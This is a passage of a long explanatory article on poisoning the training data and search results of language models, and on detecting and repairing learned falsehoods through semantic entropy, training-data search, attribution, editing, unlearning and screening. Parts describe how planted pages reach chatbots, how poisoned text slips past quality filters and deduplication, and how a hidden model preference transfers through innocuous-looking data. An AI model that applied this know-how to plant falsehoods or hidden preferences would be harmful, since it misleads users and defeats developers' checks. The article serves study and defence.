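Whether a chatbot repeats a planted claim also depends on competing pages. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published her own article claiming the hot-dog title, but when someone asked a chatbot, it still named Germain as champion. Germain couldn't remember whether the chatbot was Google's or ChatGPT. He thinks it named him because several other pages repeated his claim, including his BBC article, which explained that the claim was false. Debunking a falsehood can therefore strengthen it in search results, as it can in training data.

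These were demonstrations by individual journalists, who didn't report how many times they asked each question or how often the false answer appeared. We can't tell whether Claude rejected the page, failed to find it or didn't search. A better test would give all the chatbots the same page and repeat the question with search on and off.

Germain also found companies using the method for profit. Some AI answers about a medical product relied on a fake study that a company had put online, and some financial advice came from sponsored articles. He mentioned research in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the "best" product or service cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Such a ranking isn't necessarily false, but a user who doesn't open the link may take it for an independent judgement.

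### Google's change of policy

Google has since changed its definition of spam to cover the practice. Search Engine Land compared the two versions of the policy. The old one referred only to deceiving users or manipulating search systems into ranking content highly, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google may act against sites that break the rule.

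Google changed the wording of its spam policies on 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google said it wanted to clarify that its existing policies covered all of Search, including AI answers. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, connects the new wording with the BBC investigation, but also reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules. The timing alone doesn't show that Germain's article caused the change.

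The policy addresses errors that come from search. If Google removes a false page from its results, its AI summaries should stop relying on that page. The removal doesn't affect copies that crawlers have already collected for training, and other companies' chatbots may use a different index.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

Researchers disagree about how much the same distinction matters for state propaganda. The best-known dispute concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has audited chatbots' answers about such claims and argues that the network is "grooming" AI models by publishing in bulk. According to a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, chatbots instead refer to the network because searches return propaganda when few reliable outlets have covered a subject.

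The two explanations predict different results. If bulk publishing has changed what models learned, they should repeat the claims with search off. If gaps are responsible, the false answers should mostly concern obscure subjects, cite the network's pages, and disappear when search is off or when reliable reporting appears. Both explanations could be partly right, because publishing millions of pages will fill many gaps, whether or not any of the pages end up in training data.

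The choice of questions can also change the result. A question that repeats a narrow false claim in the propagandist's own words is likely to match the propagandist's pages. In PoisonedRAG, texts written to match particular questions almost always reached the model, but they hardly ever turned up for other questions. An audit built from a propaganda network's claims can therefore reveal a weakness and still overstate how often ordinary users encounter it.

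A newer case raises the same problem. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, published on 1 October 2026, describes a website that presented itself as an American think tank. The site published a hundred reports in nine days, totalling more than half a million words, and 73 of the reports appeared within two days. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. *The Guardian* had described the operation as an attempt to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments.

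A chatbot can use a web page for one answer without the developer ever training on it. Contrary to the column's warning, a chatbot taking in text from the internet doesn't mean that the company will keep the text forever and use it as training data.

Half a million words, or roughly 670,000 tokens, is also less text than the models in Slocum and colleagues' training experiments usually needed to adopt a single claim. A hundred reports on a range of subjects would probably have more influence through search, where one well-matched page can be enough. The column includes no chatbot answers that would show whether the site has had an effect through training or search.

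## How to tell a poisoned answer from ordinary hallucination

If a chatbot still gives a false answer with web search switched off, the error comes from the model itself and may be a learned falsehood or an ordinary hallucination. The easiest test is to ask again, because an invented answer often changes between attempts while a well-learned one stays the same. This test works on any chatbot, but unpoisoned models also make stable errors, so finding the cause usually requires access to the training data.

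### Measuring how much the answers vary

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to measure this variation. Their software asks a model the same question ten times and groups the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "The French capital is Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about France's capital. The software then calculates

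SE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ten replies with the same meaning give an entropy of zero, and ten different ones give 2.30.

If six replies name Paris and four name Marseille, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92, or 0.67 nats. The table compares this invented case with two others.

| Question | Ten replies | Semantic entropy | Likely explanation |
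|---|---|---|---|
| A little-known person's birthday | Six dates, given 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times | 1.70 | The model is inventing dates |
| The capital of France | Paris 6 times, Marseille 4 times | 0.67 | Two answers are competing |
| The river nearest an obscure village | The same river 10 times | 0 | Knowledge or a learned falsehood |

A split between two answers doesn't prove that the training documents disagreed. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib, KRAS G12C, and sometimes names G12D. These labels differ by one letter, so they are easy to confuse even if every document has the right one.

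The software can also group replies incorrectly. Some replies about the launch of a British television service gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The software put them in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain even though the replies were compatible.

The formula above is the "discrete" version of the method, which only counts replies. Another version also uses the model's probabilities for those replies, but the two perform about equally well. Outsiders can use the discrete version on a closed model, as the researchers did with GPT-4, whose probabilities weren't available at the time. For longer texts, such as biographies, the software splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and measures how much new answers to those questions vary.

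Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The models tested, which included Llama 2, are now old.

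Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They treat a model that is consistently wrong because its training data was wrong as a separate problem. Their tests counted every wrong answer, including consistent ones, so the 0.79 probably understates how well the method detects arbitrary errors.

The way they sampled replies also makes a strongly learned falsehood look certain. Their software chose each token only from the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability. If the false answer has a probability of 99%, as the average preference in Churina and colleagues' heavily poisoned 3B model implies, the correct answer will never appear under these settings, however many times someone asks. At 82%, the figure implied for a poison ratio of 50%, ten replies would all be false only about one time in seven.

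### Confident errors in unpoisoned models

A stable false answer doesn't always mean that the model learned it from tainted documents, as Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They first looked for questions that a model reliably answered correctly, once at temperature zero and five times with sampling. They then put the same questions after a short introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project or two students taking a test. Neither introduction suggested a wrong answer, but the models now got some of the questions wrong.

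The researchers measured the models' certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the confident side of that threshold. These errors were also fairly stable. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of trivia questions, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random selections of errors.

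Chat training made one Mistral model more confident in its wrong answers. About a fifth of the base version's wrong answers began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's began with one that had a probability of at least 0.9.

The models were ordinary public releases, so their training data probably contained some false text. However, Simhi and colleagues excluded cases in which a model seemed to have learned the wrong answer as fact, as it would if it had thoroughly learned a falsehood. Their result is therefore good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence while still retaining the correct fact.

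In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended this into a classification based on whether the model has the correct knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer. In 9% to 43% of the cases they studied, the model was confidently wrong despite having the correct knowledge. They say a model that is confident but lacks the knowledge may have memorised false information or made up something plausible. Learned falsehoods and ordinary hallucinations can therefore fall into the same category.

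Checking whether a model can also give the correct answer doesn't show whether poisoning or ordinary hallucination caused the wrong one. Churina and colleagues' poisoned model said that hockey players hit a ball, but in some formats it described a hard rubber disc. By that test, it still had at least part of the correct knowledge, even though false documents had caused the error.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that stayed the same across 15 samples and the reply at temperature zero. The table shows how well semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from these errors and from errors that varied, in four models on two question sets.

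| Type of error | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Varies between samples | 0.82–0.92 |
| Same in every sample | 0.36–0.54 |

Scores below 0.5 mean the method rated the wrong answers as more reliable than the correct ones. This is expected because every stable error has near-zero entropy, while some correct answers vary. In larger models, varying errors were much less common, but stable ones were about as common or slightly more common. As models improve, repeated questioning may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

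Tan and colleagues don't know what causes stable errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Some of these errors were probably less certain than they looked, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes replies more alike. If an answer has a single competitor and a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1, its probability rises to 94% at 0.5. The chance that fifteen replies all give that answer then rises from 4% to 40%.

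A model can also become falsely certain over the course of a long answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that followed. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were also more numerous. He argues that a false statement becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so further errors fit naturally. This preprint by a single author at a company needs confirmation, but it could explain how ordinary hallucinations come to look certain without any false training document.

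High entropy doesn't identify a cause either. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that high entropy can't distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to retrieve the right information or from poor calibration.

A stable false answer is still weak evidence of a learned falsehood. Suppose 100 false answers include 10 learned falsehoods, 9 of them stable, and 90 ordinary hallucinations, about 22 of them stable. A stable false answer then has a 29% chance of being a learned falsehood, up from 10% for false answers overall, but it is still more likely to be an ordinary hallucination. The result depends heavily on these invented figures, and nobody knows the real ones for a commercial chatbot.

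### Finding the claim in the training data

A developer can check whether the training documents contain the claim. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including the chat-training data.

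OLMoTrace looks for parts of a reply that appear word for word in the training data. Its index sorts every position in that data alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase much like a word in a dictionary. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about 23 for a reply of average length, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard keyword score that counts the words a document shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

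Many of the matching documents are only loosely related to the reply. GPT-4o rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top document for each reply averaged 1.82. Someone still has to read the documents, because a matching sentence may come from a fact-check that quotes a rumour to reject it.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a chatbot's reply and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the reply. The model could have learned the claim from other documents or produced a common phrase on its own. A match is more convincing if the claim has unusual details, such as an invented name, and if many documents present it as true.

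Failing to find a match in the training data doesn't rule out tainted documents, because the model may have learned the claim from text with different wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with some names changed. OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches, did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name broke the match into short pieces that also appeared in many other documents.

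The same kind of index can count how often a phrase appears. An investigator could compare how many documents name the wrong river near a village with how many name the right one. This would give a rough poison ratio, though only for the wordings searched.

### Tracing which documents influenced an answer

Data attribution tries to find the documents that changed the model, whatever their wording. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its pretraining data.

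The method compares gradients. A passage's gradient is a list showing how each parameter should change to make that passage more probable. The software calculates the same kind of list for the answer being investigated. If the two lists point in similar directions, training on the passage should have made the answer more probable. The full lists would be too long to store, so the researchers compressed each to about 65,000 numbers, but the index still took 87 terabytes.

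Long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients, which can push them to the top of the results. The researchers corrected for this by scaling all the gradients to the same size. In a simplified version of their method, this raised the share of facts for which a passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten from 1.5% to 39%. The complete method reached 51.5%, while BM25, which doesn't use the model, reached 84.5%.

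To measure influence directly, Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one extra training step on each passage and checked how the probability of the answer changed. Passages chosen by attribution raised it about 2.5 times as much as those chosen by BM25, a keyword search method. Attribution is therefore better at finding the documents that make the model more likely to give an answer, which are often not the ones that state it and that keyword search is better at finding. For example, a passage about one person with an Ethiopian first name can affect the model's guess about where another person with that name died.

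The researchers also traced 1,592 wrong answers, which is close to a direct search for learned falsehoods in an ordinary model. For 28.5% of them, the top ten passages included at least one that stated the wrong answer. Many of these answers were in fact true. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key said comedian, and he is both. Most of the remaining passages shared only a name or another detail with the question, which suggests the model was often guessing from partial information.

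This suggests that ordinary hallucination caused most of the errors, but it doesn't give a reliable percentage. For nearly half of the facts, attribution missed passages that stated them correctly, so it may also have missed documents that stated the wrong answers. The model also had no chat training.

In newer tests, attribution methods still perform worse than keyword search. *DATE-LM* (2025) mixed documents that supported certain facts with 5,000 irrelevant ones. BM25, a keyword search method, placed 78% to 87% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while gradient methods placed about 5% to 23%. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the best attribution method found between 53% and 59% of the relevant documents on average. On one task with 25 rules, no attribution method found more than 30% of the relevant documents, while BM25 found all of them.

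Keyword search has an advantage in these tests because the relevant documents usually share names with the question. It would do worse if many documents implied a false claim without stating it in similar words. An investigator could use keyword search to find candidate documents, then train a copy of the model on them to see whether the answer changes.

### Comparing models before and after exposure

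A developer can compare a model's saved checkpoints to find when its answer changed. Suppose the log-likelihood difference for a question falls from 3.8 to 0.4 between two checkpoints, and the suspected documents appeared in the training data between them. Other documents from that period could also have caused the fall. To test this, the developer can repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint without the suspected documents. If the difference then falls only to 3.5, those documents account for about 3.1 of the 3.4 drop.

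This comparison is stronger evidence than a matching sentence because it shows what happens when the documents are missing. But it is expensive, and one repeat may not be enough, because models trained on the same false text can differ widely, as they did in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment. Tian and Rizoiu, like Churina and colleagues, compared models in related ways, but both teams had planted the false claims themselves, so their work doesn't show how accurately such a comparison would identify unknown documents in a real collection.

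Comparing existing models with different training data is easier but less conclusive. When Snoswell and colleagues compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, for example, the models also differed greatly in size. A fair comparison requires models whose training data differ only in the suspect documents, like the clean and contradictory copies that Pham and colleagues trained.

A second model can still help detect stable errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to spot wrong answers from the internal numbers of the model that wrote them, then added a classifier that used another model's internal numbers for the same text. This raised AUROC on stable errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The method estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong but does not identify the cause.

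Most of these tests require access that only the developer of a closed model has.

| Test | What it requires | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Repeated replies | Yes |
| Text search | The training data | No, though they can search public web archives that the developer may have used |
| Data attribution | The training data and the model's parameters | No |
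| Comparing checkpoints | Saved versions and a record of the training order | No, though they can compare released versions |
| Comparing models with different data | Two otherwise similar models | Only roughly, because products differ in many ways |

Activation patching, which replaces a poisoned model's internal numbers with those of a clean copy, also requires the parameters. Outsiders can find a suspicious answer and a plausible source on the web, but they can't prove that the source caused the answer.

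### Agreement between chatbots

Someone who doubts an answer may ask a few other chatbots. Chatbots don't make mistakes independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

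When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate or came from the same company. But models from different companies don't always err independently. One model from Google and another from Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

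Shared training text is one plausible reason that different chatbots give the same wrong answer, since many developers start from Common Crawl. A false claim that appears on thousands of crawled pages can end up in the training data of several models, so five chatbots that repeat it may be relying on the same pages. But Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much training text the models shared, and some wrong options may be plausible enough that any model would tend to choose them.

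*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Tan and colleagues seem to contradict this, because Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's error was stable. But that percentage is out of all those questions, including ones Llama answered correctly, and the models wrote free answers instead of choosing from a short list. A second chatbot can therefore expose many errors, but its agreement is weakest as evidence when a falsehood is common on the web.

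If one chatbot consistently makes a claim that all the others reject, the cause may be specific to that model, and its training data is a reasonable place to look.

### What benchmarks miss

A poisoned model can repeat a false claim and still do well on a standard benchmark, as Oermann's team found with medical tests. If a planted claim changes the answers to three of MMLU's 14,042 questions, for example, the score falls by about 0.02 percentage points. That drop is too small to notice, because the margin of error for a model that scores 70% is about 0.8 points.

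All wrong answers also count the same toward an accuracy score. If a model used to give various wrong birthdays for someone and now always gives the same planted one, its accuracy hasn't changed. Evaluators would have to record the actual answers to see the difference.

Using another model to grade the answers adds a risk. Kim and colleagues tested judges that marked an answer as correct if it matched their own. These judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted errors they shared. If the judge and the model have learned the same falsehood, the judge will mark it as correct.

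To find a narrow falsehood, testers need questions about its subject, in several wordings and tasks, with answers that people have checked independently. For an unreported attack, the main difficulty is knowing which subject to test.

### Comparing the three failures

Repeating a question won't expose a triggered breakdown unless the question contains the trigger. If a user's prompt has already caused a breakdown, a tester can remove half of the text, see whether the problem remains, and keep dividing the half that causes it. For a one-word trigger in a 1,000-word prompt, this would take about ten rounds. An unusually long or confusing prompt can also make a clean model fail, so the tester should try the suspected phrase in other prompts.

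The table brings together the signs of each failure. None of them is conclusive alone.

| | Ordinary hallucination | Learned falsehood | Triggered breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Missing or poorly stored knowledge, or a failure to retrieve a known fact | Training documents that present a false claim as true | Planted documents that link a trigger to a behaviour |
| Spread of answers | Often wide, but sometimes zero | Near zero if the false claim dominates, or split between two answers if documents conflict | Normal without the trigger; with it, random text or a fixed behaviour |
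| Useful test | Repeat the question, then search the training data for the claim | Search the training data, then compare the model with a copy trained without the suspected documents | Remove parts of the prompt until the behaviour stops |
| Likely remedy | Let the model decline to answer, or give it a reliable source | Correct or remove the documents and retrain, or give it a reliable source | Remove the planted documents and retrain, or train directly against the behaviour |

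## What prevents or repairs the damage

The surest way to remove a learned falsehood is to delete the documents that teach it and retrain the model from scratch. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* that this usually takes too much computing power to be practical. Developers therefore try to keep false text out of the training data. If that fails, they can try to correct the finished model or check its answers.

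### Recording where text comes from

Extraction programs usually treat an article and the comments under it as a single document. Graf and colleagues propose separating them, so that developers can delete the comments or filter them more strictly. Deleting every comment would stop the attack they studied wherever the program recognised the comment section, but it would also discard useful text, such as readers' corrections to the article.

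Graf and colleagues also suggest using a text's provenance, meaning where it came from and who could have written it. A developer could give less weight to pages that accept comments from people without accounts. Most comments on those pages are presumably honest, so this too would make less use of good text.

A developer could compare snapshots of a page from different crawls to see which text is new. Keeping only text that appears in two snapshots taken weeks apart would exclude most of the short-lived Wikipedia vandalism that Carlini and colleagues studied. However, the model would learn about recent events later, and the method wouldn't work for pages the crawler has visited only once.

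Nobody has measured how well these three proposals work. Website owners could also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post or moderating comments. In Graf and colleagues' sample, 85.2% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, so changing its default settings could affect much of the web.

Provenance doesn't establish whether a statement is true. A record can show that a university published a page, but the page may still contain a scanning error like "vegetative electron microscopy".

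### Why filters catch gibberish more easily than falsehoods

Quality filters assess how a page is written, and a false sentence can be written as well as a true one. A perplexity filter, for example, penalizes improbable tokens. Suppose a 500-token page has an average penalty of 2.5 per token. In one copy, an attacker changes a single word, replacing a token that has a probability of 90% with one that has a probability of 0.01%. In another copy, the attacker replaces 100 tokens with random ones, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000. The first change barely raises the average penalty and the second raises it substantially, so the filter could reject the random text but accept a false statement made by changing one word.

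| Change to the page | Average penalty | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| One false word | 2.52 | 12.4 |
| 100 random tokens | 4.16 | 64 |

A filter that rejects pages with a perplexity above 50 would remove the gibberish, but a threshold low enough to remove the false word would also reject nearly every normal page.

A developer could have a language model check the facts on each page. But the checker may have learned the same falsehood, and checking trillions of tokens would be expensive. The checker would also have to recognise fiction and articles that quote a rumour only to reject it.

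Deduplication had no effect on planted comments when it compared whole documents. Comparing paragraphs should catch an identical comment on thousands of pages, but an attacker can easily have a language model vary the wording.

The same filters may protect some languages less than others. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker may more easily saturate the web in a language with little online text, because there are fewer genuine pages alongside the planted ones.

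Open projects such as OLMo, DCLM and FineWeb publish their data sources and cleaning tools, so outsiders can measure what gets through. Attackers can also use the tools to test their text before posting it. Graf and colleagues conclude that current filters weren't designed to detect planted text. One of the researchers, Noah Smith, also works at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, so this assessment comes partly from a developer. Meta has described its filters for Llama, as He and colleagues noted, but a list of filters doesn't show how much planted text gets past them.

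### Poison that looks harmless

Some poisoned examples contain nothing a filter can detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a model with a hidden preference to write short replies to ordinary requests. They deleted every reply that visibly referred to the subject of the preference, then trained other models on the rest. These models often acquired the preference, even when they were made by a different company than the first model's.

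The researchers tested 11 defences that examine or alter the training data. Even a filter built with knowledge of the attack method and the promoted subject flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the promoted subject when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
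|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a random 10% of examples, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Filter with full knowledge of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on poisoned examples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewrite every reply | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the filter and rewriting as marginal, but rewriting cut three of the four preferences by at least half in this model. It had less effect in the larger GPT-4.1. No defence worked against all four preferences.

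The attack used fine-tuning data, which outsiders can't usually reach through a web page. In the main tests, every example was poisoned. In a smaller experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. The share of poisoned examples therefore seemed to matter more than their number, so adding clean data should weaken the attack. The result concerns preferences, so it doesn't show that a model can learn a specific false fact from examples that never mention it.

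Testing the model after training caught some of what the filters missed. When the researchers questioned the models directly, a second model flagged a problem in every test of a poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Adding correct text

The r − p formula suggests that a developer can weaken a false claim by adding true documents on the same subject. If 100 documents name the wrong river near a village and 100 name the right one, reducing the poison ratio from 50% to 10% would take another 800 correct documents. The developer would also have to know the claim was a problem.

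A trained model can learn a correction through continual pretraining, the same process that taught it the falsehood. True passages change the model strongly at first and less as its answer improves.

General chat training is less dependable, since planted product preferences faded in Graf and colleagues' larger models but lasted in Zhang and colleagues' models. Training on documents about the claim itself is more direct.

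Work by Slocum and colleagues suggests that those documents should be varied and include the consequences of the fact, since this helped planted claims spread to related tasks. The researchers planted falsehoods and didn't test corrections, but a true fact should be easier to teach because it fits the rest of what the model has learned.

The main drawback is the amount of training required, since Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to plant one claim. Narrow training can also damage unrelated abilities, even when the training sentences are true.

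### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing is meant to change one fact without a long training run. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT start with a question, its subject and the new answer. They compute what certain layers would have to output for the model to give that answer, then slightly change the parameters so that the layers output it.

Early tests of model editing reported success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the methods more realistically in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They collected 19,249 questions from standard question sets and tried to correct those that Llama 2 7B Chat had answered wrongly. Six editing methods corrected 38.5% of these wrong answers on average. The best corrected 61.1% and the worst 1.2%.

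Much of the difference came from how the earlier tests generated answers. For example, the correct answer to "Whom did the photographer Grete Stern marry?" is Horacio Coppola. If the model started with the wrong first name, the earlier tests replaced it with the right one before the model generated the next token. They also cut the reply off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later errors.

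Rewording the questions reduced success further. On Llama 3 8B, ROME corrected 69.1% of answers to the original questions and 57.0% of answers to reworded ones. Edits also interfered with each other, and average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits. These models are old and small, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edited models did much worse when the test asked whether a statement of the new fact was true or false than when it asked for the new answer itself. This suggests that an edit can teach a model to produce certain words without changing how it uses the fact.

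Corrections made in one language may also fail in another. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 pairs of questions in Chinese and English for *CLM-Bench*, each with a false answer for the editing program to insert. The table shows their results for 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT. The scores give partial credit for answers that contain some of the right tokens.

| Language of the edits | English question | Reworded English question | Chinese question | Reworded Chinese question |
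|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75% | 39% | 44% | 45% |
| Chinese | 20% | 19% | 63% | 57% |
| Both | 73% | 39% | 63% | 57% |

The model would probably have scored close to 44% in Chinese even without the English edits. Another method, PMET, scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English regardless of the language of the edits, which suggests that it changed very little. If these were the model's scores before editing, almost nothing carried over from one language to the other. Editing in both languages worked in both, but a developer would have to repeat every correction in every language.

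Hu and colleagues found that the English and Chinese edits changed the model's internal numbers in nearly unrelated directions. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across more languages. Making the model represent different languages more similarly helped edits carry over between languages, but it didn't consistently make the edits succeed and sometimes reduced the model's other abilities.

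The evidence is more encouraging for methods that teach a model to reason from a corrected fact. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports accuracy above 80% on facts written as ordinary text, including in a test across languages. It also reports better results than a rival method on reworded questions. These figures come from the method's developers.

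### Unlearning a false claim

Unlearning trains a model to make certain text less probable. A common method reverses the usual training update on passages that contain the false claim and trains normally on passages the model should remember.

Unlearning can remove a falsehood without teaching the model the correct answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers Marseille 85% of the time, Paris 10% and Lyon 5%. If unlearning removes Marseille and leaves the other two in the same proportion, the model will answer Paris 67% of the time and Lyon, now an ordinary hallucination, 33%. Also training the model on correct text should prevent this.

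Lu and Koehn (2024) tested unlearning on invented news in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B on real English articles and on fake versions in one of nine languages, then gave the models clean chat training. When the fake articles were in English, unlearning them in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question.

When the fake articles were in a language other than English, unlearning in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions but only 55% of those to questions in the articles' language. Unlearning in the articles' language removed 97% of the false answers in that language but increased those in English by 11%. A developer who tested only in the language used for unlearning would have thought that both repairs had worked.

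The researchers also tried unlearning in 20 other languages at once. This increased false answers in languages outside the set, including by 30% in English. The best approach was to use half English text and half text in the language of the fake articles, which removed nearly all the false answers in every language tested. To use this approach, the developer needs to know which language the fake articles were in.

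Skow and colleagues tested many more languages, in 174 combinations of language and script. They trained models on facts about fictional authors and stopped each unlearning run once it had removed at least 95% of what the model had gained in the training language. The table shows how much of this removal carried over to questions and answers in other languages.

| Unlearning method | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Share left in the worst language |
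|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 71% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 30% | 49% |
| RMU | 18% | 75% |

On average, GradDiff made the answers in other languages less likely than they were in a model that had never learned the facts. That is a sign of excessive suppression, so although GradDiff looks best, its high score doesn't mean it removed the facts cleanly.

A model that has unlearned a fact can still give it when asked in a different script. In one case, researchers used Hindi questions in Latin letters to remove a fact. The model's score for the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for questions in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for questions in the usual Hindi script. Wording also mattered. After unlearning, the score for an author's name was 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when it was phrased as a question.

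Unlearning in every language did more damage to facts the model was supposed to keep. Skow and colleagues therefore developed a way to choose a few languages from which unlearning should spread widely to the others. Compared with choosing languages evenly, this reduced the targeted information left in the other languages by 8% to 27%, so much of it remained. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning mostly affects the language it is done in, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French.

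### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

A developer can check what a model writes without changing the model. The medical screen that Oermann's team developed compares a chatbot's statements with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts. For example, a link labeled "treats" might connect the drug metformin to type 2 diabetes.

To check the sentence "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes", a program of this kind has to do the following:

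1. Find the medical terms "metformin" and "type 2 diabetes".
2. Match them to entries in the graph, allowing for synonyms.
3. Identify the claimed relationship, "treats".
4. Look for that link, and flag the sentence if the graph doesn't contain it.

The graph doesn't depend on the chatbot's training, so a falsehood can't pass the screen just because the model gives it a high probability. According to NYU Langone, the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content from poisoned models in a simulation. It works with any language model and runs almost in real time on ordinary consumer hardware.

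That figure is the screen's recall, the share of harmful content that it catches. Its precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and F1 combines the two measures. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 81.3% and an F1 of 85.7%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3% would give an F1 of 86.3%. If the F1 is right, precision was about 80%.

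The screen's precision would probably be lower in everyday use. If half the statements in the test were harmful, a precision of 80% would mean that the screen also flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if 1% of a real chatbot's statements were harmful, only 4% of the warnings would be correct, and doctors might start to ignore them.

The screen also depends on a reliable, current graph. It could flag a correct statement about a new drug that the graph doesn't include yet, and approve a treatment that doctors have abandoned. A graph built automatically from journals could have picked up bixonimania from the *Cureus* article before its retraction. Simple links also leave out much of what matters in medicine, such as the dose, the patient's age and exceptions.

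### When a model should say it doesn't know

Training a model to abstain when it is unsure should reduce ordinary hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' 3-point penalty for wrong answers would encourage a model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If it does so, it will stop guessing at facts it is unsure of, such as people's birthdays.

However, the model can rely only on its own probabilities, and tainted documents change them. The table applies this 75% rule to some of the log-likelihood differences used earlier for Churina and colleagues' 3B model, assuming that the model considers only one correct and one false answer.

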